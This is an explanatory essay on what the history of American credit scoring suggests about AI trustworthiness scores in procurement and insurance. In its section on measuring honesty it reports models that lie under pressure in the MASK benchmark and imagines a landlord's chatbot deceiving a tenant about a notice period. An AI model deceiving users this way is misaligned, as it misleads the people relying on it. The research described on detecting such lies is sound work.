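# What the history of credit scoring predicts for AI trustworthiness scores

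## What is a credit score, and what would an AI trustworthiness score be?

A credit score is a number, computed from a person's borrowing record, that ranks people by their estimated chance of repaying. Lenders in the United States use it to decide whether to grant a loan and at what interest rate. The best-known one is the FICO score, named after its designer, Fair Isaac Corporation. The common version runs from 300 to 850, and higher is better. FICO (2026) put the national average at 714 and reported that 90% of the top US lenders use the score.

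An AI trustworthiness score is a number or grade meant to tell outsiders how honest or reliable an AI system is. Companies that buy AI systems, and insurers that cover the damage these systems cause, now ask for this kind of evidence, and several bodies already offer scores or certificates. It is not yet clear whether any of these will become a market standard. Credit scores became one over several decades, with disputes and new laws along the way, so their history is a natural basis for predictions. How well those predictions apply depends on how similar the two kinds of score are, and judging that requires some detail about how a credit score works.

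### From loan records to points

Model builders start from loans whose outcome they already know. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes the usual procedure, and the Board's staff followed industry practice to build their own scorecard. They drew predictors from the June 2003 credit records of 301,536 anonymous people, then used the same people's December 2004 records to see how they had handled their accounts over those 18 months. A person counted as "bad" if an account fell 90 or more days behind or failed in some comparable way, and as "good" otherwise. Bads are scarce because most people pay, and a traditional rule of thumb is to include at least 1,500 of them in the sample.

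The Federal Reserve Board's staff had 312 candidate attributes for each person, such as the age of the oldest account, and kept the 19 that predicted best. The Board noted that about a fifth of the people in the sample had neither of the two commercial scores it had obtained, mostly because they had too few active accounts. The industry calls a record with few accounts a thin file, which FICO defines as one with fewer than three. Some thin files still get a score, and the Board's staff estimated a separate scorecard for them, but the thinnest have too little data to be scored.

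Each attribute then needs a weight. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, a 2026 paper, describes the classical workflow. The builder cuts an attribute into ranges and replaces each range with its "weight of evidence". To calculate this, the builder divides the share of all goods that fall in the range by the share of all bads that do, then takes the natural logarithm. If people who use more than 90% of their credit limit make up 5% of the goods and 20% of the bads, the weight of that range is ln(5/20), or about −1.39. A logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, then finds the coefficients that best predict the logarithm of the odds of repayment from all the attributes at once. Using them all at once matters because attributes overlap. Heavy users of credit also tend to pay late, for example, so an attribute that predicts well alone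 may add little to the others.

The regression produces a log-odds figure such as 3.4, which few loan officers would care to read. The last step rescales it into points. The documentation of toad, a software package for building scorecards, gives the usual formula:

score = offset + factor × ln(odds)

Here the odds are good loans to bad ones. The factor equals the number of points that should double the odds, divided by ln 2. The offset pins one chosen score to one chosen level of odds. SAS's *Create a Scorecard with a Logistic Regression Model*, a tutorial from a statistical software company, lets 20 points double the odds and sets 600 at 30 good loans to 1 bad. That gives:

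factor = 20 / ln 2 = 28.85

offset = 600 − 28.85 × ln 30 = 501.9

score = 501.9 + 28.85 × ln(odds)

A score of 620 therefore means odds of 60 to 1. The default rate is 1/(odds + 1), which is 1/31, or 3.2%, at 600 and 1/61, or 1.6%, at 620. A borrower whose score equals the offset, 501.9, is as likely to default as to repay. If the regression coefficient for their attribute is 1, the heavy credit users above lose 40 points relative to a range with a weight of zero, because their odds are a quarter as good.

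These settings are illustrative and are not FICO's formula, which is proprietary. The toad documentation instead uses odds of 50 to 1 at a score of 600, which means a default rate of 2.0%. A score therefore can't be translated into a level of risk without knowing which odds it stands for.

### Ranking power and calibration

Ranking power and calibration are two different strengths a credit score can have. A score has ranking power if it places people who will repay above people who will default. It is calibrated if the default rates it implies match the rates lenders later observe, so 3% of loans with a predicted default risk of 3% end in default.

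The usual measure of ranking power is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the share of all possible pairs of one defaulter and one repayer in which the defaulter had the higher predicted risk, with ties counting half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. *Calibration of Machine Learning Classifiers for Probability of Default Modelling* (2017) shows that the AUC reveals little about calibration. On a toy dataset, halving every predicted probability left the AUC at 0.91, since the order had not changed, but worsened the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, from 0.17 to 0.26. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) gives a more extreme case, in which a model assigns every repayer a risk just under 50% and every defaulter a risk just over it. The model ranks perfectly, but its probabilities are badly calibrated.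 Conversely, a model that gives everyone the average default rate is well calibrated but useless for choosing between applicants.

Credit scores rank borrowers well by risk. In figures from Fair Isaac (FICO) that the Federal Reserve Board reproduced in 2007, about 40% of new accounts went bad among people who scored below 520, against less than 1% among those at 760 or above. But FICO does not promise that its scores are calibrated. In an undated article on what investors call "FICO drift", it explains that the score orders borrowers by risk at a given time and is not a fixed estimate of that risk. The odds of repayment at a given score peaked early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when government relief kept defaults low, and then fell back, though the order of borrowers held throughout.

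A bank that wants to lend to the safer half of its applicants needs only their ranking, but a bank that sets interest rates also needs the actual default rate. If loans to borrowers scoring 600 default 6.4% of the time when the scorecard implies 3.2%, the bank has twice the defaults it priced for, even if the ranking is still correct. Lenders deal with this by checking scores against their own recent loans and adjusting their cutoffs. Similarly, an insurer of AI systems needs the expected frequency of losses to set a premium, and even an accurate ranking of models doesn't provide it.

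The lender can be called the relying party, because it acts on the score, and the borrower is the rated party. The rater computes and issues the score. In American consumer credit, several firms share that role. Fair Isaac designs the model, and the national credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) run it on their records. Lenders decide who gets a loan, and each picks its own cutoff. The Federal Reserve Board found no universal threshold for acceptable risk. With AI, the rated party is usually the developer and the relying party a buyer or insurer, while the rater might be a testing firm or a certification body.

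### What an AI score would have to measure

Even a credit score needs a careful definition of the event it predicts. The Federal Reserve Board's data included two commercial scores. One predicted whether at least one of a person's existing accounts would become seriously delinquent, and the other predicted whether a randomly chosen account would. "Trustworthiness" is much vaguer than either. Buyers mostly use it to mean honesty or reliability, and both are easy to confuse with accuracy (how often a system's statements are true).

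*Truthful AI* (2021), by Evans and colleagues, defines the distinction logically. A system is honest if it believes whatever it states, "undeluded" if whatever it believes is true, and truthful if whatever it states is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but an honest system can still state something false. Suppose a tenant asks an AI system how long the notice period is. The law changed from 30 days to 60 after the system's training ended, and the system answers 30, as it would to anyone who asked. The answer is false but honest. If a landlord's chatbot instead represents the period internally as 60 days but tells the tenant 30 because its instructions favour quick departures, its answer is both false and dishonest.

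Accuracy and honesty also diverge in tests. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked models neutral questions to find out what they believed, then pressured them to say otherwise, and counted conflicting answers as lies. They did not count evasions or cases where a model had no consistent belief. Across 27 models of the time, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60). A rater who used accuracy as the measure of honesty would have ranked many of these models in the wrong order for honesty.

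Some philosophers want a stricter standard. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) objects that the definition by Evans and colleagues could count a system as honest even if it carelessly repeats falsehoods it should have recognised, or sincerely reports a convenient false belief. The paper counts both as dishonest because they give the listener reason to distrust. That is closer to what a customer means by honesty, but the narrow sense has an advantage for a score. Honesty here means that a system does not state what it represents internally as false, so carelessness shows up under accuracy, where a rater can check it against the facts.

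The narrow sense also has a drawback, because someone has to infer what the system represents internally, whereas a lender can record a missed loan payment without any such inference. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined" when researchers cannot determine what a system represents internally. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four kinds of lie detector and concluded that none yet supports high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

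Reliability is easier to observe. It is how consistently a system performs a task correctly across repeated tries and changed conditions. An average success rate doesn't show this consistency. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures it across repeated tries by taking each task's success rate p, computing (2p − 1)², and averaging the results over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the rest has the same 50% accuracy as one that succeeds on every task half of the time, but the first gets a consistency of 1 and the second gets 0. A buyer can keep the first agent away from the tasks it fails, but can't predict when the second will fail. An agent that fails at everything also gets a 1, so consistency alone is not reliability. The paper also tests changed conditions by rewording instructions, for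 example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Across the 15 models it tested, reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

The gap between what models can do and what they do reliably persists even on tasks that people find trivial. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, grouped into families of four close variants. The models could solve nearly all of the prompts when given several tries, but their results varied substantially between repeats and between variants that differed only on the surface, especially in basic visual perception.

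An AI trustworthiness score could rate a model, a product built on it, or the vendor's governance. Suppose a bank buys a customer-service assistant from a vendor that built it on another company's model. A rater could test the model alone. It could test the deployed product, which adds instructions, company documents and filters, and which may give wrong answers because of an outdated document even if the model is excellent. Or it could examine the vendor's governance, including who reviews changes and what happens after an incident. *Auditing large language models* (2023) divides audits in the same way, with governance audits looking at process and audits of models and applications looking at performance. A vendor could therefore earn a good governance certificate and still sell a bad product. Credit offers a partial parallel for the first two, since a general score rates the person and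 a mortgage scorecard adds facts about the particular loan. It has no obvious parallel for governance, because lenders score a household's payments without inspecting its bookkeeping.

### How to draw predictions from one case

The American credit score is a single case, and people study it because it succeeded. Around the time it spread, computers became cheap, local credit bureaus merged into national ones and card lending grew. One success is not enough to tell which of these changes mattered, and neither is a list of similarities between credit scores and AI scores. The Federal Reserve Board had the same problem when Congress asked how scoring had affected access to credit. Borrowing became more common among families between 1983 and 2004, when general-purpose scores arrived, but the economy, technology and financial regulation also changed, and the Board could not cleanly separate their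 effects.

To judge what this history predicts, we can take one development at a time, identify the condition that produced it, and check whether that condition holds for AI scores in procurement and insurance. FICO launched its general-purpose score in 1989, and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac adopted it in 1995, according to Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms* (2022). Earlier lenders who wanted a model based on credit histories had to gather data on the same people twice, with a long wait in between. By the late 1980s, according to the Federal Reserve Board, they could get historical files from any one of the national bureaus or buy a ready-made score. The general-purpose score depended on these cheap, pooled records of past behaviour. If AI raters can get such records for systems already in use, there is reason to expect a general-purpose AI score;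 otherwise, the 1989 launch is weak evidence that one will emerge, even if the products look similar.

Deciding which condition led to a development is a historical judgement that may be wrong, so each one needs its own evidence. If the condition is missing, something else may still bring the development about. For example, a government could order every supplier to carry a score even if no one had pooled the records.

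## How did one credit score become the American standard?

American lenders collected information about borrowers for more than a century before they had a common score. In 1841 Lewis Tappan founded the Mercantile Agency in New York, the forerunner of Dun & Bradstreet, to report on country storekeepers who bought goods from city wholesalers on credit. According to *The Narrative and the Algorithm* (Lipartito, 2011), local lawyers sent in reports without pay because they expected to get the collection work if a storekeeper failed. Clerks entered the reports in huge ledgers and read them aloud to subscribers, who could take notes. This was slow, but it kept the contents from people who had not paid. It also limited the risk of libel suits, since the law protected such reports only if they went to creditors with an interest in them.

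The reports were narratives about a person's character and conduct. The agency relied on lawyers partly because its customers would not supply the facts. A wholesaler wanted to know how a storekeeper treated other creditors, but did not want to tell rivals which of its own customers paid well. Lipartito treats this reluctance as a permanent feature of credit reporting, since any lender that pools its records risks losing its best borrowers to competitors.

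### Custom scorecards

Reporting on consumers followed in the 1870s and 1880s, according to *Credit Scoring in the United States* (Kiviat, 2019). Department stores also employed credit managers, who interviewed applicants and judged their dress and manner. In the 1930s a few firms, most notably the Chicago mail-order company Spiegel, began to award points for factors such as occupation, marital status, race and neighbourhood. The designers chose these factors partly based on what they thought showed moral character.

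The first known statistical study came from David Durand, a doctoral student who worked with the National Bureau of Economic Research. *Risk Elements in Consumer Instalment Financing* (Durand, 1941) took samples of good and bad loans from lenders and compared what the borrowers had put on their applications. Bank accounts, steady employment and large down payments were more common among the good loans, so Durand counted them as favourable signs. Income made no difference in most of the samples of cash loans, perhaps because lenders had already turned away people who earned far too little.

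Durand combined the factors into formulas and found that they predicted better than any single factor, but he doubted that lenders would get much use from them. He had no data on character or past payments, his samples contained only people whom lenders had already accepted, and only trained mathematicians could follow the method. Kiviat notes that lenders largely ignored the study. The missing payment records turned out to matter a great deal. The scores that later became standard use only credit bureau records, which include past payments, and leave out income and occupation.

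Fair Isaac first made credit scoring simple enough for loan clerks to use. Poon's *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (2007) tells the company's history from interviews, mostly with former employees. Fair Isaac's founders wrote to 50 large lenders to offer a statistical system for choosing customers. Only American Investment, a St. Louis finance company, replied, and it had its first scorecards by 1958. Clerks in small loan offices had no calculators, so Fair Isaac designed a printed card that needed only addition. The clerk asked each question, looked up the points for the answer and added up the total.

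Analysts built each of these scorecards from a single lender's records. They travelled to loan offices and photographed handwritten ledger cards page by page, and women working at home turned the images into codes for punch cards. Development cost about $32,000, and the scorecard applied only to that lender, so the same applicant could be rated a good risk by one lender and a poor risk by another. Lenders could still save money with a scorecard, because a credit report cost two or three dollars and some applicants had enough points without one. One analyst recalled that these savings sometimes covered the cost of development.

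### Legal standing

Scoring also gained support from the law against credit discrimination. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its amendments banned the use of sex, race and certain other traits in lending. The Federal Reserve implemented the act through Regulation B, which classifies every method of judging applicants as either an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" credit scoring system or a "judgmental" system. A scoring system that fails the tests for the first category counts as judgmental.

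The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2022) lists four such tests:

- The system must rest on data that compare creditworthy with non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period.
- Its purpose must be to judge creditworthiness in the lender's legitimate business interests.
- Its builders must develop and validate it by accepted statistical methods.
- The lender must revalidate it periodically and adjust it when its predictive power declines.

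A lender may get such a system from someone else, so a score that one company sells to thousands of lenders can qualify. But each lender must check the system against its own loans once it has enough of them. If the system fails this check, it no longer qualifies for that lender, even if it still does for others.

BankersOnline's *Credit scoring systems under Reg B*, a guide on a trade website, explains that the status matters only if a scoring system takes the applicant's age into account. Lenders may still use systems that don't meet the definition, which count as judgmental. Regulation B therefore didn't require anyone to adopt scoring, and the exemption can't explain much of scoring's growth. Kiviat points to a broader effect of the government presenting scoring as a consistent way to decide, free of human prejudice: a lender accused of discrimination could cite its scorecard in its defense.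 Fair Isaac's president told Congress that lenders used scoring in 20 to 30% of credit decisions by the end of the 1970s. The general-purpose score came a decade later, so the law helped scoring spread well before it could have helped any one score become the standard.

### Pooled records and a common scale

A general-purpose score depends on pooled records, which did not exist at first. In the 1960s more than 2,000 credit bureaus kept their files on paper. The historian Josh Lauer, in an interview excerpted in History News Network's *Where Did Credit Reporting Come From*, explains that the number fell to five and then to three over the next two decades. Firms with capital came into a town, bought the local bureaus and computerised their files. In 1968 the president of one computerised bureau told a congressional committee, whose members thought he was joking, that he could retrieve any of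 20 million files in two minutes. Computers also changed what the files contained. Kiviat describes how bureaus adopted standard codes, such as 30, 60 or 90 days late, which thousands of lenders could report in the same way.

By then lenders also had far more applications to process. The share of American households with a general-purpose credit card rose from 16% in 1970 to 68% by 1998. In the early 1970s, Bank of America took about a week to decide on a card application, because staff read the form, pulled credit reports and sometimes telephoned employers. Lauer told Marketplace that individual vetting took too long. With a score, one more decision cost lenders almost nothing.

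Fair Isaac began using credit bureau data to help banks market credit cards. Banks used to choose whom to mail card offers by giving a bureau a list of absolute requirements, which eliminated many good prospects who failed just one. In the late 1970s, Poon reports, the company began to build scorecards from bureau records alone, so that a bank could rank people who had never applied to it. These were also custom products at first, and national lenders found they needed a separate one for each bureau. Their complaints pushed Fair Isaac towards generic scorecards that ran on the bureaus' own computers. A small or new lender could use one without any loan records of its own.

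Fair Isaac was not the first to sell scores through the bureaus, but it had already built custom systems for nearly every important lender in the country. It asked these customers to demand its score, and they did. When the bureau TRW, now Experian, tried to withdraw from negotiations at the last minute, lenders threatened to take their business elsewhere. All three bureaus were offering the score by 1991. Their records differed, so Fair Isaac needed a different formula for each, but it scaled the results so that the same number meant the same level of risk at all three. Lenders could then switch bureaus without changing their cutoffs.

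The score spread because a few large customers could put pressure on a few data suppliers, and because the scoring company favoured none of those suppliers. Even Poon's interviewees, who had reason to remember their own company as the driving force, did not attribute the score's success to a superior formula.

### The mortgage buyers

Mortgage lending was slower to change. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from lenders, which gives the lenders money to lend again. They bundle the loans into securities, which they guarantee and sell to investors. Because the companies do not meet the borrowers and the investors do not see the individual loans, both need some way to know what they are buying.

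Before scoring, the two companies relied on written rules. A memo from Duke University on the history of mortgage underwriting describes "knock-out rules", which excluded any loan that broke a single limit, such as the maximum ratio of debt to income. *From New Deal institutions to capital markets* (Poon, 2009) recounts that lenders interpreted the rules differently, so one lender's A-minus loan resembled another's B. Brokers also merged reports from several bureaus into one document and could "fix" entries in the process. Fair Isaac first proposed a score based on these merged reports, but the mortgage companies refused because they knew brokers could alter them. A score that the bureau computed from its own files was harder to tamper with.

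In a letter to the industry on 11 July 1995, Freddie Mac asked lenders to use bureau scores and gave 660 as the approximate FICO threshold for prime loans, those of the best quality. In the company's own data, borrowers who scored below 620 were 18 times as likely to go into foreclosure as those above 660. In the American Banker interview *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring*, Ann Schnare, a senior vice president at Freddie Mac, said that research on actual mortgages had shown that the scores were predictive. She added that a statistical approach reduced costs and, unlike knock-out rules, let a borrower's strengths offset weaknesses. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae also built the score into the software that lenders used to prepare loans for sale.

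Fannie Mae adopted the same threshold by October, and industry insiders told Poon that it had little choice. Once Freddie Mac screened by score, lenders could offer the loans it rejected to Fannie Mae, whose written rules did not screen them out. Fannie Mae would have ended up with a growing share of the worst loans, a problem economists call adverse selection.

The companies could have fed raw bureau data into their own formulas instead of using FICO scores. Fannie Mae later did so, when the secrecy of the FICO formula became a political issue, but it still required lenders to submit FICO scores with their loans. Poon infers that Fannie Mae no longer needed the score to judge a loan but still needed it to describe the loan to investors, who wanted to compare its securities with others. If she is right, a score can stay in use as a shared way to describe risk, even among users who can predict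 better without it.

### Did scoring improve lending?

The best direct measurement comes from a single company that made used-car loans to people with low incomes and poor credit records. Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2009), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending*, compared its loans from 2000 with those from the year after it introduced scoring in June 2001. To compare similar borrowers, they sorted the earlier applicants into the risk categories the company used later. Profit rose by about $1,000 per loan, on an average principal of around $9,000.

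About half of the gain came from lending more carefully to risky applicants. The company had required a down payment of at least $600 from everyone, but it now asked the riskiest applicants for as much as $1,500. Fewer of them bought cars, and those who did defaulted less often, which raised profit by about $1,200 per high-risk loan. Safer applicants got larger loans and better cars. They defaulted about as often as before, but the larger loans earned more at interest rates near 30% a year.

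The study had no comparison group of dealerships without scoring, and the number of applicants fell by 12% between the two years as the economy slowed. But the gains appeared at every dealership, and controls for local unemployment and house prices did not reduce them. A more serious limitation here is that the company had not used credit bureau records at all before 2001, so the $1,000 reflects new data and new loan terms as well as the scoring formula. The company also built its own score instead of buying a general one, because nearly all its applicants were at the bottom of the usual range. The study is good evidence that scoring can raise a lender's profit, but it doesn't show that lenders gain from all using the same score or that borrowers were better off.

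Scoring may also have made up for differences in local judgement. Profits had varied widely between dealerships. The 2009 draft found little sign that they converged, but the published version, *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending*, reports that they did. It suggests that scoring substituted for knowledge about customers that some managers had and others lacked.

The evidence is weaker for the country as a whole. The Federal Reserve's 2007 report found that people with higher scores defaulted less often in every major demographic group, and judged that scoring had "likely" made credit cheaper and easier to get. It gave plausible reasons, including that lenders could quickly assess a competitor's customers from anywhere in the country. But it had little direct evidence, partly because scoring had been widespread for so long that few lenders without it remained for comparison.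 Collecting data before most buyers adopt AI trustworthiness scores would make it easier to tell whether the scores improve purchasing.

### Lock-in

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac still accept the model they adopted in the 1990s, now called Classic FICO. For decades it was the only one they accepted. *Credit Scores* (2026), a page by the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates both companies, describes the attempt to replace it. In 2018 Congress passed a law requiring a process for validating newer models. In October 2022 the agency approved two, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, which can take account of rent payments and which it considers better at predicting default. The three credit bureaus, which lenders once pressed into carrying the FICO score, own VantageScore and sell it as a rival.

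The agency originally planned for lenders to submit both new scores with every loan from late 2025. In January 2025 it dropped that date after the industry objected. In July 2025 it announced that lenders could choose between VantageScore 4.0 and Classic FICO, but the mortgage companies did not start accepting VantageScore 4.0 until April 2026, and then only from selected lenders. They began accepting it from all approved lenders on 9 September 2026. As of October 2026, lenders still could not submit FICO 10T scores, and Classic FICO had no retirement date.

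The new models may be better, but lock-in makes switching hard because lenders have to change their software and contracts, and investors have to learn how to interpret the new scores. A VantageScore of 700 does not necessarily correspond to the same default rate as a FICO score of 700. In 2024, the mortgage companies therefore published VantageScore 4.0 scores for tens of millions of past loans so that investors could see how borrowers at each level had repaid. They added the first such data for FICO 10T in July 2026. On 30 September, they also aligned their upfront fees across the two models in use.

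Some of the delay came from the approval process rather than switching costs. The Code of Federal Regulations requires four phases for approving a model, from a call for applications to an assessment of its effects on the mortgage companies' business, and the agency changed its plan along the way. But when the agency consulted the industry, lenders and investors asked mainly for time, data and coordination. Almost 20 years earlier, a Citibank analyst had given Poon the simpler explanation that "frankly, bankers hate change."

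Lock-in also affects the score's price. Poon observed in 2007 that people in the industry talked about the FICO score more for its cumulative cost than for its novelty. While the mortgage companies accepted only one model, a lender who found the fee too high could not drop the score and still sell them loans. The FHFA now lists lower costs and competition among its reasons for letting lenders choose. It is hard to tell so soon after the September opening whether choice will lower prices, especially since lenders who have paid to adapt to one model may see little reason to pay for another.

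### Who could play the mortgage buyers' part in AI?

Credit scoring became standard in two stages. To use scoring, a lender needed only enough past loans and applications to make a formula worthwhile. A single shared score also required pooled records, and it became most firmly established once powerful buyers had to judge loans they would never inspect and describe them to others.

Large buyers of AI systems meet the conditions for the first stage better than those for the second. A bank that wants a customer-service assistant can try several on its own customers' questions before it signs a contract. It doesn't resell the assistant to investors, so it doesn't need a score that outsiders understand. It is more like the car lender, which built its own score to suit its unusual customers. We should therefore expect large buyers to develop custom tests. Small buyers can't afford them, so they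 are the more likely customers for a general score. If a government required a score from its suppliers, private buyers would still have no reason to use it unless it gave them useful information.

Insurers are in a position more like that of the mortgage buyers, and reinsurers even more so. A reinsurer takes over part of the risk on policies that other insurers have written. If it covers thousands of small businesses that use AI systems, it can't examine each system, and it has to explain its total exposure to its investors. If one large reinsurer refused to cover systems below a certain grade, insurers would offer the rejected risks to its competitors. Those competitors would soon have the same reason to ask for the grade as Fannie Mae had to ask for credit scores in 1995. The grade would spread this way only if it predicted losses and a few reinsurers took on most of the business. Fannie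 Mae and Freddie Mac had federal charters and together set the terms for most of the mortgage market, which gave them more influence than a private reinsurer is likely to have.

Pooled records may be the hardest condition to meet. Freddie Mac could justify a threshold of 660 because it had years of data on which borrowers had lost their homes. A reinsurer would need comparable data on AI failures and the claims that followed. But insurers have the same reason as Tappan's wholesalers to keep such records to themselves, and vendors are reluctant to publicise their failures. Without the data, a reinsurer could still demand a common grade, but it would have to choose the cutoff by judgement, much as Spiegel chose its points in the 1930s.

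## Where are AI trustworthiness scores already used in buying and insuring AI?

Buyers and insurers already ask for evidence about AI systems, without waiting for pooled records of AI failures. The US government now requests documents, and sometimes test results, from companies that sell it language models. A San Francisco company insures AI agents (systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions) only if they pass its certification. A Chicago start-up gives organisations a numerical score for how well they govern their use of AI. These schemes measure different things on different scales, so buyers can't compare results across them.

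### The case for a score

Supporters of certification usually start from the economist George Akerlof's 1970 argument about the market for "lemons", American slang for bad used cars. *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, a Digital Trust Council paper by Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), applies it to AI. Buyers who cannot tell a carefully built system from a less careful one marketed in the same language will pay less for both, so the careful vendor cannot recover its costs.

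Suppose half of the AI customer-service assistants on sale are good and worth $100,000 a year to a buyer, while the other half are poor and worth $40,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $70,000. If a good assistant costs $80,000 a year to provide, including testing and safety staff, its vendor loses money at that price and either leaves the market or cuts the testing. Buyers then expect poor assistants and offer only $40,000. A score that reliably separated the two would let the vendor of a good assistant charge between $80,000 and $100,000, and both vendor and buyer would gain.

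Vendors could publish more about their systems, but Papakonstantinou and colleagues doubt that this would solve the problem. A company that publishes its system's weaknesses reveals them to regulators, competitors and people who might sue it, which puts it at a disadvantage to companies that publish little. Buyers also have limited reason to believe disclosures that nobody has checked.

The evidence that this is happening in AI is weak. The paper cites a survey of 56 people in venture capital. Of these, 73% thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small, and investors' answers don't show that customers underpay for good systems. Large buyers can also run their own trials, so they are better informed than Akerlof's car buyer. The argument is more convincing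 for small buyers, and for faults that appear only after months of use.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues also reviewed ten existing instruments, including laws, management standards and benchmarks, and rated how well each gives the market a usable signal. They judged that six gave none and three gave a partial one. Only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss mark aimed at consumers, got their top rating. They propose independent certification in several tiers, with the higher tiers reserved for systems that can show they benefit the people they affect.

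The paper's model for how AI certification could spread is SOC 2, an audit of how securely a company handles its customers' data. No law made SOC 2 compulsory, but corporate buyers began to demand it, and vendors without it found it hard to sell to them. The paper therefore recommends that buyers build AI certification into their procurement rules and that insurers build it into their prices. It acknowledges that certification may otherwise change little, because many buyers choose on price, convenience or brand. SOC 2 is good evidence that procurement can spread an audit without a law, but weaker evidence that it can spread a score, because a SOC 2 auditor checks whether a company follows its security procedures and doesn't have to predict how often it will lose data.

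### Federal procurement

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which set two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it should not manipulate answers in favour of a dogma. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (memorandum M-26-04, 2025) sets out how agencies must apply them.

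The memorandum is dated 11 December 2025. Every solicitation for a language model after that date must include contract terms on the two principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and they should also amend existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. National security systems are exempt. When it solicits offers, an agency must request four things from the vendor:

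- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, in which the developer summarises matters such as training, known risks and benchmark results
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

An agency that needs more assurance, for example because the public will use the model, may ask for further information, such as the developer's instructions to the model, the results of tests for political bias, and the vendor's benchmark scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy. The agency may not get all of it, because the government often buys models through resellers, who depend on the developer's cooperation.

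The memorandum doesn't set a pass mark, name a benchmark or define honesty, and the scores come from the vendors' own evaluations. One vendor could submit a result from the MASK benchmark, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, and another could submit one from a test of factual accuracy under the same heading. The agency would have no common scale for comparing them.

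The Office of Management and Budget directs agencies to state in the contract that the requirements are material to eligibility and payment, so that an agency can terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum sets no penalty for a low score. The memorandum expires after two years, in December 2027, unless the Office extends it. That leaves little time for a standard to take hold compared with credit scoring, where Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have accepted Classic FICO since the 1990s.

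The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, goes further and says that they should include minimum accuracy and performance thresholds in solicitations when AI is a predominant function of the purchase. Each solicitation sets its own numbers, which makes sense because the department's systems might do anything from summarising documents to monitoring equipment. But it also means that the thresholds won't form a common standard.

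The department's contract clause requires vendors to verify every year that their systems still comply, and to keep records of their tests for bias, accuracy and reliability. If a vendor fails to fix a violation within a set period, the department can withhold payment for the affected work, suspend parts of the system or end the contract. It can also record the failure in the vendor's past-performance evaluation, which federal agencies consult when they choose suppliers. These entries could slowly become a shared record of how vendors' systems have behaved, a little like a credit file. For now the record would have large gaps, because it would include only violations that officials noticed and wrote down, and because the letter exempts management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the national laboratories.

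The clause defines truth-seeking in terms of factual, grounded and accurate outputs with documented limitations. This definition mostly covers accuracy, so a vendor could satisfy the clause without testing its model's honesty.

Like Regulation B, the rule that gave credit scoring a legal definition in the 1970s, both documents encourage measurement without choosing a score. But Regulation B recognises a scoring system as statistically sound only if data on past applicants support it. M-26-04 has no such test for benchmarks, so an agency can collect honesty scores without any evidence that they predict how a model will behave in government use. Freddie Mac did much more to create a standard in 1995, when it named both a score and a threshold.

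### Why insurers are excluding AI

Companies that use AI need insurance partly because vendors accept little liability. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by Gregory Allen for the think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI's standard business contract limits its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Other developers offer comparable terms, with an exception for intellectual property claims. A company that pays $200,000 a year for an AI assistant and then loses a $5 million lawsuit over the assistant's advice could recover at most $200,000 from the vendor.

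Many business insurance policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, which insurers call silent cover. In July 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and co-authors from insurers, universities and AI developers published *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. The report found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may sit in conventional policies that weren't designed for them, according to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Insurers have therefore taken on a risk without charging for it, and their customers can't be sure that a claim will succeed.

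In January 2026, Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy language for US insurers, made available three exclusions that let insurers remove cover for generative AI. According to CSIS, over 60 groups of property and casualty insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI, mostly using this wording. The news site The Information reported in April that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers.

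These figures count insurers that want the option to exclude AI, and fewer have used it. AIG, for example, obtained approval for an exclusion but said it had no current plans to apply it. Some of the proposed wording is very broad. The insurer W.R. Berkley's version would exclude claims that involve "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a policyholder could lose protection because of an accusation alone. John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

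Insurers added these exclusions partly because they know little about how their customers use AI. They often can't see which model a company runs or whether it has the safeguards it describes. The companies with the riskiest systems are the keenest to buy cover, the same adverse selection that pushed Fannie Mae towards credit scores. Past claims offer little guidance on cost because they range from the C$812 that Air Canada lost over its chatbot's advice to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. A score that predicted losses would help insurers decide which customers to accept and what to charge them.

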